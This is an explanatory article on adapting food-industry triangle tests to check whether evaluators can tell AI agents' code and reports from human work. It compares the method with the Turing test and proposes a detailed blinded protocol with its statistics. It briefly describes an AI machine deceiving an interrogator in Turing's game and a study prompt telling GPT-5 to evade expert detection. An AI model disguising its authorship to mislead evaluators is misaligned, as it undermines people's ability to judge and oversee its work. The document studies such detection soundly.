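# Triangle tests for telling AI work from human work, and their use as forecasting milestones

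## What is a triangle test, and how does it differ from a Turing test?

A triangle test checks whether people can tell two kinds of thing apart. Each evaluator gets three samples, called a triad, with two from one kind of source and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. Food and drink companies use the method to learn whether customers would notice a new sweetener or a cheaper malt. In principle it works just as well on things that people write or build, including the kinds of work that AI systems now do too.

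In a triangle test, for example, two programmers and an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself) might each write a function that reads a server log and returns the ten slowest requests. The experimenter removes the names, gives each file a random three-digit number and hands all three to an experienced programmer, who has to pick the odd one out. She might notice that solution 417 copes with an empty log while the other two crash, or that 862 has a comment on every line. She answers with a number, which the experimenter marks right or wrong. She doesn't have to say that an agent wrote that solution, or even know that an agent took part.

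### Six orders and a one-in-three guess

The triad above is a two-human triad, which can be presented in the order AAB, ABA or BAA, where A is the human work and B is the agent's. The experimenter can also build a two-AI triad, with one human solution and two by agents, in the order ABB, BAB or BBA. *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2018), from the American standards body ASTM International, specifies using all six orders equally often and assigning them at random in groups of six.

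This is because the odd sample comes first in two of the six orders, in the middle in two and last in two. An evaluator who always picks the middle sample, for example, therefore gets two out of six right, the same as someone picking at random would get on average. The share of correct answers expected from guessing, here one in three, is called the chance rate.

ASTM doesn't allow "no difference" as an answer, so an evaluator who can't tell the samples apart must guess, and can note in a comment box that she did. *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality*, Dawson and Harris's 1951 review for the US Department of Agriculture, describes an older procedure in which judges first said whether they noticed any difference and only then picked out the two identical samples. A cautious taster could opt out at the first step, and then nobody would learn whether she would have chosen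 correctly. Judges in 1951 often also said which sample they preferred. ASTM now rules that question out within the test, because the choice an evaluator has just made may bias her next answer.

The null hypothesis is that the evaluators can't perceive a difference and are all guessing. If 30 evaluators judge one triad each, guessing should produce about ten correct answers, and eleven or twelve would not be surprising. In ASTM's table, the minimum count for rejecting the null hypothesis at the usual 5 percent level is 15, because 30 people who were all guessing would get 15 or more right less than 5 percent of the time.

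A count that high is statistically significant. A lower one is a null result, which doesn't prove that the two kinds of sample are the same, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Someone who wants to show sameness has to reverse the logic, as ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Sensory Analysis—Triangle Test* (2025), the current edition, explains. The experimenter assumes a meaningful difference, at or beyond a limit fixed in advance, and checks whether the data rule it out. This is called an equivalence test. The evaluators do the same thing in both cases, and only the starting assumption and the tolerated risks of error change.

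Significance depends on the number of evaluators as well as on how different the samples are, so researchers also want a measure of the difference itself. One is the proportion of true detections, which is the estimated share of answers based on a perceived difference rather than a guess. Another is d-prime, the perceived distance between the two kinds of sample, measured in units of perceptual noise. This noise is the variation in how the same thing strikes a person from one time to the next. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) traces the idea to radar engineers, who needed to know how far an aircraft's echo stood out from the random electrical activity in their equipment. For tasters, the noise comes from saliva, fading memory of the previous sip, and any unevenness in the food.

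### From the brewery to the standards

According to *A personal history of sensory science* (Heymann, 2019), the Seagram distillery in Louisville, Kentucky, invented the triangle test in 1941, and the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen invented it independently in 1943. Bengtsson and Helm described Carlsberg's principles of taste testing in 1946, and Helm and Trolle wrote about selecting a taste panel the same year. David Peryam, who had devised the Seagram version, published an account with Swartz in 1950.

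According to The Oxford Companion to Beer's *triangular taste test* (2012), records show that Carlsberg used the test much earlier, in 1923, and made it common practice in the mid-1930s. Heymann's dates are better documented because she ties each one to a published paper, while the Companion's entry doesn't identify the records. It's still quite possible that Carlsberg used the test long before anyone there wrote about it.

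In the test's early years, results at Seagram led directly to recipe changes that management approved, and breweries also used the test to screen tasters. The Oxford Companion to Beer lists both comparing beers and screening tasters as common uses today. The procedure is the same for both, but the meaning of a wrong answer depends on what the experimenter already knows. A wrong answer counts against the taster if the beers are known to differ, but it is some evidence that the beers are alike if the taster is known to be skilled. With programs or reports, the experimenter may not know whether the samples differ or whether the judge is skilled, so a run of wrong answers is hard to interpret.

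Two standards now govern the method, ASTM E1885 and ISO 4120. The third edition of ISO 4120, *Sensory analysis* (2021), extended the method beyond food and drink and added guidance on the statistical model behind d-prime. The standard still deals with differences that people perceive with their senses, so applying the method to software or research reports is a further step.

Both standards require the products to be homogeneous, a condition that work by people and agents doesn't meet very well. If people can often distinguish two samples of the same product, ASTM suggests that another method may be more appropriate. Unlike two glasses of beer from one keg, two programmers' solutions to the log-file task are different from each other. An evaluator may notice that one programmer is far more careful than the other programmer and the agent, pick that solution as the odd one, and get it wrong.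 So a correct answer means something different than it does in a brewery, because the agent's work has to stand out from the human work by more than one person's work ordinarily stands out from another's. When d-prime is calculated, the variation among human programmers is part of the noise.

### Other ways of asking the question

The triangle test belongs to a family of difference tests. ASTM's *sensory evaluation standards* include separate methods for the duo-trio test, the same-different test (the evaluator judges whether two samples are the same or different) and the tetrad test (the evaluator sorts four samples into two pairs). Most studies of AI work use pairs or single items. The format matters when interpreting a score, because 60 percent correct is well above chance in a triangle test but not far above it with pairs.

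| Format | What the evaluator sees | Question | Chance rate | What the evaluator must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle test | Three samples, two from one kind of source | Which is the odd one? | One third | Nothing about either source |
| Paired test | One AI and one human sample | Which is the AI's? | One half | What AI or human work looks like |
| Duo-trio | A reference and two unknowns | Which unknown matches the reference? | One half | Nothing beforehand; the reference is the guide |
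| ABX | Two references, A and B, and an unknown X | Is X like A or like B? | One half | Nothing beforehand; the references are the guide |
| Single item | One sample | Human or AI? | One half, if both are equally common | What AI work looks like, and how much suspicion is enough |
| Three-alternative test with a named attribute | Three samples, two from one kind of source | Which has the most comments, say? | One third | Which attribute to look for |

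In food research, a paired test usually names a quality. Dawson and Harris give the example of asking which of two pieces of meat is more tender. "Which of these did the AI write?" is the same sort of question, but people have far more experience judging tenderness than authorship. Suppose an evaluator sees that one program has many comments and the other has none, and mistakenly believes that heavy commenting is a human habit. She will repeatedly choose wrongly, and her score will fall below one half even though she perceives the difference. In a triangle test, the same perception gives her the right answer, provided the comments distinguish the odd sample from the other two.

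Duo-trio and ABX tests avoid the problem by supplying an example. Peryam also devised the duo-trio test at Seagram in 1941, Heymann reports. Bell Labs introduced ABX in 1950 for testing sound, and its best-known use today is probably checking whether listeners can hear the effect of audio compression. In both formats, the evaluator only has to match a sample to a reference. This is reasonable for recordings, because the same recording may reappear, but a single reference program may be a poor guide to how people in general program. A lucky guess is also more likely with two options than with three, and ASTM notes that a triangle test reaches the same level of significance with fewer evaluators than a duo-trio test.

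The single-item question, "human or AI?", looks the most natural but has the most awkward flaw, because the answer depends partly on what the evaluator perceives and partly on where she draws the line between the categories. That line varies from person to person and, for the same person, from day to day. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a taster who has to identify slightly rancid samples. In their illustration, the taster catches 68 percent of the rancid samples but also reports rancidity in 30 percent of the samples that aren't rancid. If something makes the taster readier to report rancidity, both percentages rise, even though the taster's sense of taste hasn't improved. This is called response bias. An evaluator who has just read an article about AI cheating may likewise catch more of the agent's programs and accuse more of the human ones.

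Researchers can correct for response bias by counting correct detections and false accusations separately. They can also mostly avoid it by forcing a choice between samples, because an evaluator who must pick one of three programs can't call all of them AI. The same-different test is still open to response bias, because the evaluator has to decide how big a difference must be before it counts, and that threshold is no more stable than the line between "human" and "AI".

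The test most similar to the triangle test is the three-alternative test that names an attribute. It can use the same triad, but the evaluator is told what to judge, such as the number of comments, and can ignore everything else, including variable names and structure. This test needs fewer answers than a triangle test to detect a difference if the experimenter has chosen the right attribute. With the wrong attribute, evaluators will miss whatever actually separates the agent's work from the programmers', even if they judge that attribute accurately.

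The main attraction of a triangle test for AI work is that neither the evaluator nor the experimenter needs a theory of what AI work looks like. New models appear every few months, and the habits that gave away last year's code may be gone from this year's. However, ISO states that the method does not reveal the size or direction of a difference, or which attribute is responsible. An answer counts as correct whether the evaluator spotted better error handling in the agent's solution or a tell, meaning a feature such as unusual spacing that reveals the source but has no bearing on the quality of the work.

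### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test, which he called the imitation game, in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the first version, an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, so that the contest is between a machine and a human. Most people have this last version in mind, and researchers still run it, using language models as the machine.

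In the terms of the table, the imitation game is a paired test, not a triangle test. It has three parties, but one is the interrogator, which leaves only two sources, one of each kind. The chance rate is therefore one half, and the interrogator needs some idea of how a human being answers questions. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Since 70 percent is still 20 points above guessing, he was predicting that interrogators would often be fooled, which is a weaker claim than that they'd be unable to tell.

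The bigger difference is the conversation. Turing's interrogator chooses the questions and can pursue a strange answer, while the machine is trying to deceive. In one of his sample exchanges the respondent takes about thirty seconds over an addition and then gets it slightly wrong, as a person might. A machine playing the game well has to hide what it does better than people. In a triangle test the experimenter can simply ask the agent and the programmers to do the task as well as they can, and nobody has to pretend to be anything. (An agent that does the task much better than the programmers will then stand out for that reason.)

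Because the samples in a triangle test are finished, the evaluator can't ask whoever wrote solution 862 why it sorts the whole log when it only needs ten entries, a question that might immediately reveal whether the writer was a human or an AI. But the samples can be programs or reports that took days to produce, which a five-minute chat couldn't cover. Thirty evaluators can also judge the same three files, whereas each interrogator in a Turing test has a slightly different conversation.

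## How would a triangle test of agent and human work be set up?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a triangle test of work by AI agents, or a detailed proposal for one. Anyone who wants to run such a test has to borrow from the food standards and from studies in other formats.

The nearest thing to a trial is an informal reader survey, Refactoring English's *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?* Its author, who is writing a book on writing for programmers, spent 16 hours on a design document (a plan for a piece of software) for a photo-sharing app. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote another in a few minutes, which made a two-AI triad. But the survey asked readers which document was human, so it was a three-alternative test with a named attribute rather than a triangle test. Just under half chose correctly, against a chance rate of one third. The survey used only one triad,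 and regular readers may have recognised the author's voice.

Two papers on the automation of AI research propose related evaluations, but neither is a triangle test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result like a conference submission. The graders know that an agent wrote it and don't have to pick out an odd one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest giving the same tasks to AI-only, human-only and human-AI teams. A triangle test also needs matched work of this kind, but Chan and colleagues would use it to compare the teams' performance.

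Forecasters sometimes predict that AI work will be hard to distinguish from human work without specifying a test. One forecast in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, was that an AI would make a short film that the author, "not a film buff", would find hard to distinguish from festival shorts. This forecast includes a judge and a comparison group, but not how many films the judge would watch or how many mistakes would show that the films were hard to distinguish.

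### What counts as one sample

For software, the most useful precedent is a March study by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by agents and 47 by people, without being told the source. They decided whether they would accept each patch on its own, so this was not a triangle test, but most of the practical problems are the same.

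A sample could be a single patch, which is easy to collect and quick to judge. But patches can be very small. The human patches METR sampled changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves an engineer or an agent little room to do anything distinctive. A null result with patches that small would be unsurprising.

A sample could also be several contributions from one source, such as five patches by the same engineer, so that an evaluator can notice recurring habits. *Human or Machine?* (Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi, 2026) gives some reason to think this matters. The researchers showed 67 economics students and other undergraduates game-theory problems one at a time and asked whether a professor or GPT-5 had written each one. The average evaluator was right 50.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet when the researchers pooled all 2,680 answers, they could reject the hypothesis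 that the two sets of problems were alike. Pooling answers isn't the same as showing one evaluator a portfolio, but the result shows that a difference nearly invisible in one item can be detected across many.

How much work each sample should contain depends on the claim being tested. Single patches suit the claim that an agent can fix a given bug the way an engineer would. If the claim is that an agent could take over a contributor's work for a month, evaluators should see a month's work, even though each triad then takes far longer to read and the experimenter can run fewer of them.

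### Which samples go together

Half the triads should contain two pieces of human work and one of AI work, and the other half should contain two pieces of AI work and one of human work. The experimenter should report the scores for the two kinds of triad separately, because they can differ greatly.

Suppose that solutions differ only in their number of comments. The agent always writes ten, while engineers range evenly from none to twenty. The evaluator groups the two solutions with the closest counts and names the third as the odd one. In a two-AI triad, both AI solutions have ten comments, so she is right practically every time. In a two-human triad, the agent's count falls between the engineers' counts half the time, and she then never picks the agent. When both engineers fall on the same side of the agent, she picks it half the time. Her score on two-human triads is therefore 25 percent,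 which is worse than guessing. Her average across the two kinds of triad is about 62 percent, which doesn't represent her performance on either kind.

The agent in this example writes as many comments as the average engineer and differs only in that the number varies less from one solution to the next. Two-AI triads are very sensitive to this uniformity. Two-human triads come closer to testing whether an agent's solution falls outside the range of engineers' work, so they matter more for a claim that an agent's work could pass as an engineer's.

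The two human samples in a two-human triad should come from different people. If one engineer wrote both, the evaluator can match them by that engineer's habits, such as using short variable names, and pick out the AI sample without noticing anything specific to AI. Using one engineer also creates a practical problem, because someone who solves the same issue twice remembers the first solution.

It's less obvious what the agent equivalent of two people is. Two runs of one model with the same instructions are more like one person doing the task twice with no memory of the first attempt, while two models from different companies, as in the design-document survey, are more like two people. Either choice is defensible, but the human sample will usually be easier to spot when both agent samples come from the same model, so the experimenter has to report which kind of pair the evaluators saw.

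### Giving everyone the same brief

METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes in twelve Python repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). For each task, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model gets the repository as it stood before the fix and the text of the issue (the bug report or request that prompted the fix). An engineer can start from the same material.

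The person who originally fixed the bug usually had more information than the agent does. OpenAI points out that issues and fixes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the issue text may not fully specify the task by itself. METR also notes that its agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Comparing an agent's patch with the historical fix is therefore convenient but unfair, and it would be better to pay engineers to solve the issue afresh. A third engineer should first check that the issue text contains enough information, and anything missing should be given to everyone.

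A common deadline is more sensible than equal working time when one source needs 16 hours and the other a few minutes. The testers should also record how much time and money each source uses. Agents may stop well short of a limit. Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs six days and $3,000 of model use, and more than half the money was left at the end.

Everyone should also get the same template and maximum length, because evaluators notice length and draw different conclusions from it. In the design-document survey, some readers called the AI documents bloated, but the human document was the longest, and others mistook it for AI work mainly because it was verbose.

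The agent's instructions can also bias the test. Golub and colleagues used a short prompt of the kind an instructor might write and a longer one that told GPT-5 to evade an expert who would be trying to identify its problems. An agent that follows the longer prompt is partly trying to disguise its work, so a test of ordinary work should omit that instruction or treat it as a separate condition. The experimenter can reasonably improve the prompt in other ways, as METR did for a few hours in its *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study of agents' patches. This should be done on issues that won't appear in the test, and the prompt should then stay unchanged.

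The last thing to equalise is access to the answer. In the design-document survey, Claude had earlier reviewed the human version at the author's request, and the author later wondered whether some memory of it had influenced Claude's own document. With repositories, a later version containing the fix may be online, so engineers and agents should both work without access to it.

### Who counts as human?

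An experimenter can compare agents with people working alone, people using AI, or mixed teams. Unaided people give the clearest contrast, but they are becoming hard to find. In a February update on a separate experiment about developer productivity, METR (2026) reported a significant increase in developers declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who signed up. The engineers who still volunteer for unaided work may not be typical, so the experimenter should pay them well and, as Chan and colleagues recommend for their own comparison, report how skilled they are.

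Human-authored work from public repositories may still have been shaped by agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before adding them to a project. Among the human-authored pull requests with a recorded review, 52.93 percent had reviews only from agents and 25.21 percent only from people. A person may have written the original change and then revised it on an agent's advice.

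There is also no natural boundary between agent work and human work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on the automation of AI research, does not cleanly separate the places where AI helps researchers from those where it replaces them, because real workflows mix the two. A triangle test does need a boundary, because every sample must have an agent or human label before anyone can mark an answer right or wrong.

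It's better to record how the work was produced, and decide beforehand which label each kind of history gets, than to assign labels by counting lines. An engineer who changes one line of an agent's 50-line patch may have fixed the only thing that mattered.

| Label | How the work came about | Place in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | A person did everything, without generative AI even for review | The human source |
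| Assisted | A person planned and wrote the solution, with AI suggestions or AI review | A separate human source, never mixed with unaided work |
| Steered | An agent wrote the solution, and a person gave feedback, edited it or chose among attempts | Outside the main test, or a source of its own |
| Autonomous | An agent worked from the brief alone | The AI source |

Engineers in the unaided group should work on a machine without AI tools, and those in the assisted group should log what they asked the AI for and what they accepted, because self-reports won't be enough to establish how much each engineer used AI.

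With these labels, an experimenter can run triads that compare autonomous work with unaided work, autonomous with assisted, and assisted with unaided. The last comparison shows how much AI assistance has already changed what engineers produce.

That will matter more as assistance becomes normal. Chan and colleagues cite an Alphabet figure that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. If most engineers come to accept whatever a model suggests, and the agent in the test runs on the same model, evaluators will do little better than guess, even if the agent is no better than it was a year earlier. The human work will have become more like the agent's, and a test whose human samples are all assisted can't separate this change from an improvement in the agent.

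One remedy is to collect people's unaided solutions now and keep them unpublished, so that future models can't train on them and experimenters can compare later agents with the same people. Old public code may well be unaided too, but it is a worse substitute because a model may have been trained on it and nobody can recreate exactly what its author knew at the time.

### What to hide, and what hiding costs

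Ordinary reviews need blinding because knowing the source can affect the verdict. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, most of whom said they had less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, though the survey didn't observe them reviewing. Triangle tests need blinding for a simpler reason, since an agent's name in a commit message gives away the answer.

Some of the cleaning is uncontroversial, such as removing names, email addresses, timestamps, branch names and the metadata that version-control software attaches to each commit, or saved change. METR put its patches into a private copy of the repository and removed stray debugging files, which it had never told the agents to delete. Every sample should be cleaned in the same way. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), a study in which raters judged whether people or AI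 had written short justifications for decisions, shows the risk of uneven cleaning. The researchers sensibly threw out texts that revealed their source, but they also dropped human statements of fewer than three words and corrected typos in the rest, which made the human writing look tidier than it was.

Harder cases arise when a giveaway is also a defect. In the design-document survey, the agents' diagrams had overlapping elements that would have instantly given away which work was theirs, so the author removed the diagrams from all three documents. This also hid something the agents did badly.

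Golub and colleagues went much further, using Gemini 3.0 Pro to reduce each problem, whether written by a professor or by GPT-5, to a terse summary of its game theory. A second stage wrote a new problem from that summary, and the original solution still had to fit it. This put every problem in the same voice. Evaluators who saw only the problems showed no sign of being able to tell the sources apart, but when evaluators also saw the solutions, their pooled answers contained a weak signal. After the rewriting, the professors' problems still had longer solutions relative to their length, with 2.27 words of solution per word of problem, compared with 1.66 for GPT-5's problems from the long prompt. The solutions' style couldn't explain this difference, because the same AI had written them all. No group saw the original wording, so the study can't show how much the rewriting hid.

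That treatment works badly for code. An AI that rewrites a patch may repair a bug or add one. Clear names and useful comments also make a program easier to maintain, so removing them lowers its quality. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and they rejected some of the agents' patches for such reasons. A reasonable compromise is to run an automatic formatter, which standardises spacing and line breaks, and leave names, comments and structure alone. Some tells will remain, and an experimenter can measure their effect by showing a second group of evaluators a more heavily standardised version.

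### Evaluators and their instructions

Evaluators need to know the kind of work well enough to see differences that matter. They should also report which AI tools they use and how often, because someone who works with the agent's model every day may recognise its output. The experimenter can then check whether the score depends on a few such people.

Judges should be paid for finding the odd one out. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which encourages good reviewing but not detection. Golub and colleagues paid 50 cents for each correct answer on top of a base fee. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, raters received a bonus if one randomly chosen rating was correct. Drawing one answer at random allows a larger prize for the same money, but makes the reward depend more on luck.

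Evaluators may hurry even with a bonus. The median answer in Golub and colleagues' experiment took 30 seconds, which would be far too short for comparing three patches. Evaluators should therefore have a minimum time as well as a maximum.

The rules about tools change what the test measures. Evaluators should normally be allowed to run the code, since a real reviewer would, and doing so may reveal a difference in substance that reading alone could miss, such as one solution failing on an empty file. The main test should forbid searching the web for the original fix and using AI detectors, meaning software that estimates whether AI produced a piece of work. If evaluators could use a detector, the score would partly measure the software. Golub and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on nine features, such as word counts, and it identified the source of unseen problems 67 to 70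 percent of the time, while the people were right close to half the time.

The question needs careful wording. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes a paired test that varied the instruction, asking some evaluators to find the human answer and others the AI answer. In a triangle test, the evaluator looks for the odd one out, but if she doesn't know that the sources are engineers and agents, she may sort the programs by carefulness instead of by source. It seems better to tell her what the two kinds of source are, but not which is in the majority. The drawback is that she will bring her own theories of what AI code looks like.

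After each choice, the evaluator can give her confidence and explain what she noticed, as the evaluators in *Beyond pass or fail* did. The explanations help to separate differences in quality, such as "417 has no error handling", from tells, such as "417 has too many bullet points". They aren't fully reliable, since people don't always know why they chose something.

### First attempts or best attempts

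An agent can produce fifty solutions overnight, so whoever picks which one to evaluate has a large influence on the result. If an agent solves an issue in 30 percent of its runs, and the runs are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten runs will succeed. Showing evaluators only that one would make the agent look far more reliable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written papers in blind peer review, because a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

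METR's *Research Update* avoided this by drawing one run per task at random. The later METR study asked maintainers to review mainly agent patches that had passed automated tests, and counted the others as failures. That works for measuring the share of acceptable patches, but a triangle test can't score a patch that nobody sees. If the experimenter filters the agent's solutions by whether they pass the tests, they should filter the engineers' solutions the same way and report how many from each source were discarded alongside the score.

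An agent may generate several attempts and choose among them itself. Its final choice counts as its first output, because choosing is part of how the agent works. If a person chooses, the sample is labeled as steered.

### Checking the test itself

A null result is weak evidence that agent and human work are indistinguishable if the evaluators weren't paying attention or misunderstood the task. To check for this, some triads should contain a difference that competent evaluators are almost certain to find. The experimenter can choose them by showing candidate triads to a few people beforehand and keeping those in which everyone picked the odd sample. If an evaluator misses most of these check triads in the real test, her other wrong answers aren't evidence about the agent. The experimenter has to set the rule for excluding such evaluators before anyone sees the results.

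Triads made up entirely of engineers' solutions can show whether the way the experimenter handles agents' work makes it recognizable. One of the three solutions goes through the same steps used to extract and clean agents' solutions. Evaluators should pick it one third of the time if the handling leaves no trace, and more often if it does. That solution might also stand out because its author has unusual habits, so the experimenter should rotate which of the three gets this handling from one evaluator to the next.

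*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes a similar setup for live conversation. Participants chatted by text in groups of three, with either three people, two people and one AI, or one person and two AIs. They tried to infer who their teammates were rather than pick the odd one out, but the study included both mixed compositions, and its all-human groups showed how people judge each other when no AI is present.

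Evaluators' consistency should also be checked, because experienced reviewers evidently disagree about ordinary human work. When METR gave its maintainers human patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Several evaluators should judge each triad so that one person's taste doesn't decide the result.

### A protocol for 40 repository issues

Suppose a research group wants to know whether maintainers can pick out an agent's solutions to ordinary software issues. It selects 40 issues that nobody has publicly fixed, because METR warned that its maintainers might recognise human patches already part of the project. An engineer who isn't taking part in the test confirms that each issue can be solved from its text, and another writes hidden automated tests for it.

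Each issue gets four solutions. Two engineers, E1 and E2, solve it independently without AI, and the agent solves it in two separate runs, R1 and R2, with the same model, tools and instructions. The group hires 20 engineers to cover the 40 issues, each solving four in varying pairs, so that the results don't depend on just two people. Every solution has the same deadline, must include tests, and comes with a description of at most 150 words under fixed headings.

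The first submission counts, whether or not it passes the hidden tests. If an engineer or an agent run submits nothing, the group substitutes a reserve issue, because a blank sample would give away the answer. The group also publishes how often this happened for each source, because unreported substitutions would make the source that failed more often look better than it is.

Four solutions can form four triads: both engineers with R1, both engineers with R2, both runs with E1, and both runs with E2. Any two of these triads share two solutions, so a maintainer who saw both could use what she learned from the first when judging the second. Each maintainer therefore sees only one triad per issue. The group divides the issues into four blocks and rotates the triads among four maintainers.

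| Issues | Maintainer 1 | Maintainer 2 | Maintainer 3 | Maintainer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | E1, E2, R1 | E1, E2, R2 | R1, R2, E1 | R1, R2, E2 |
| 11–20 | E1, E2, R2 | R1, R2, E1 | R1, R2, E2 | E1, E2, R1 |
| 21–30 | R1, R2, E1 | R1, R2, E2 | E1, E2, R1 | E1, E2, R2 |
| 31–40 | R1, R2, E2 | E1, E2, R1 | E1, E2, R2 | R1, R2, E1 |

Twelve maintainers work in three sets of four. Each maintainer judges 20 two-human and 20 two-AI triads, and the four in each set together judge each of the 160 possible triads once. This gives 480 judgments, with three people seeing each triad. The odd sample comes first for one of them, second for another and third for the last, assigned at random, so each of ASTM's six orders occurs exactly 80 times. Whether 480 judgments are enough depends on the size of the difference the group wants to detect, and repeated answers by the same twelve people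 provide less information than answers by 480 different people.

None of the maintainers wrote any of the solutions or took part in discussing the issues. They should know the project well, so it's easiest to take all 40 issues from one large project. If the group uses several projects, each needs its own maintainers, in multiples of four to keep the rotation intact. Recruiting twelve maintainers may be the hardest part, given that METR recruited its four from three projects by cold email.

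The group loads each solution into a private copy of the repository as a single commit, with a random three-digit number, a dummy author and the same date. It runs the project's formatter on all the solutions and removes stray files by a fixed rule. METR's maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks on the old code. In this test, each maintainer gets an offline working copy of the software to run the code and the solvers' own tests in. Maintainers may not use AI tools or detectors.

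The group also prepares eight control triads from other issues, four with an obvious difference and four in which all three samples come from the same kind of source. With these included, each maintainer judges 48 triads in four waves of twelve, with the blocks shuffled together. This takes 16 hours at 20 minutes per triad. The group tells the maintainers beforehand that some triads are checks that don't affect their bonus, because it would be dishonest to promise a reward for finding an odd sample that doesn't exist. Maintainers don't see their results until everyone has finished, since they could otherwise learn the agent's habits from early results and use them in later triads.

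For every triad, the maintainer names the odd solution, rates her confidence from 1 to 100 and writes a sentence or two about what she noticed. She doesn't say which solution she would merge, because ASTM's objection to asking about preference applies here too. A different group of maintainers can judge that.

Before the first engineer starts work, the research group publishes a plan that fixes the following:

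- the issues, the reserve issues and the hidden tests (in encrypted form until the end)
- the model version, the agent's tools and instructions, and its spending limit
- the engineers' required experience and the definition of unaided work
- the cleaning steps, including the formatter's settings
- the random draw that assigns triads and orders
- the maintainers' instructions, time limits and pay
- the rules for excluding a maintainer or replacing an issue
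- the main analysis, with separate scores for two-human and two-AI triads
- any secondary analysis, such as one limited to triads in which all three solutions pass the hidden tests.

The plan also names the only person who holds the key linking the three-digit numbers to their sources. That person has no contact with the maintainers until the last answer is in.

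## How are the results analysed, and how many judgments are needed?

The simplest analysis is to count the correct answers and work out how often guessing would produce at least as many. Suppose 30 maintainers judge one triad each. If they are all guessing, each has a one in three chance of being right, whatever the others answer, so the number of correct answers, X, follows a binomial distribution:

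$$P(X = x) = \binom{30}{x}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{30-x}$$

Adding up these probabilities from 15 to 30 gives 4.3 percent. Starting from 14 gives 9.0 percent, which is why ASTM's table puts the threshold at 15. Only a high count of correct answers can be significant in this test. Evaluators judging the agent that always writes ten comments would score 25 percent on two-human triads, which would count as a null result even though the difference is real.

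Guessers may favour one position, so the order of the samples has to be balanced. In *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, Frijters (1980) had 18 people sniff scented paper strips in sets of three and look for the odd one. When all three strips were identical, they picked the first 47 times, the middle one 26 times and the last 35 times. Frijters attributed this to the nose adapting to the smell. A maintainer reading three long patches may also favour one position.

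### Taking out the lucky guesses

Some of those 15 correct answers are probably luck. Let $P_d$ be the proportion of true detections, and assume that every answer based on a perceived difference is right. The other answers are guesses, and a third of them are right as well. The share of correct answers, $P_c$, is therefore

$$P_c = P_d + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - P_d) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}P_d$$

Solving for $P_d$ gives $(P_c - \tfrac{1}{3}) / \tfrac{2}{3}$. With 15 of 30 correct, $P_d$ is 25 percent. On this estimate, seven or eight maintainers saw a difference, and another seven or eight guessed correctly.

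Even 100 judgments give only a rough estimate of $P_d$. *sensR part1 examples*, a teaching script from the Technical University of Denmark, includes a triangle test of a sweetener in which 45 of 100 consumers answered correctly. That is above the threshold of 42 and gives an estimated $P_d$ of 17.5 percent. But the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the score runs from 35 to 55 percent, so $P_d$ could plausibly be between 3 and 32 percent.

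It's safer to treat $P_d$, here 17.5 percent, as a share of answers than as the share of consumers who can tell the sweeteners apart. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, a guide to his software for these tests, argues that people hardly ever divide into those who always detect a difference and those who always guess. A maintainer may spot the agent's work in one triad and miss it in the next. Some researchers do assume such a division. The model in *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (2024), for example, includes a fixed proportion of judges who can detect the difference.

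A test with 30 judgments is weak. If $P_d$ is 20 percent, the same formula gives a $P_c$ of 46.7 percent, so 30 maintainers will give 14 correct answers on average, one short of the threshold. The probability of 15 or more is about 43 percent, so the experiment is more likely to miss the difference than to find it. About 80 judgments would raise the probability of finding it (the test's power) to 80 percent, a common target.

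### The same samples with a different question

$P_d$ depends on the question judges are asked as well as on the products. DTU's script lists eight studies in which people judged the same products in a triangle test and in a three-alternative test with a named attribute. In the largest, 363 of 720 answers were right in the triangle test (50 percent) and 539 of 720 in the named-attribute test (75 percent). Guessers would get a third right in either test, but after correcting for guessing, $P_d$ is 26 percent for the triangle test and 62 percent for the named-attribute test. The named-attribute test had the higher score in all eight studies.

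People who seem unable to tell the samples apart when looking for the odd one can do so when looking for, say, the strongest. This is Gridgeman's paradox, or the "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators". Frijters resolved it in 1979. According to his *Obituary* (2022) in *Chemical Senses*, the named-attribute task is easier because participants already know whether the target is more or less intense than the other two samples.

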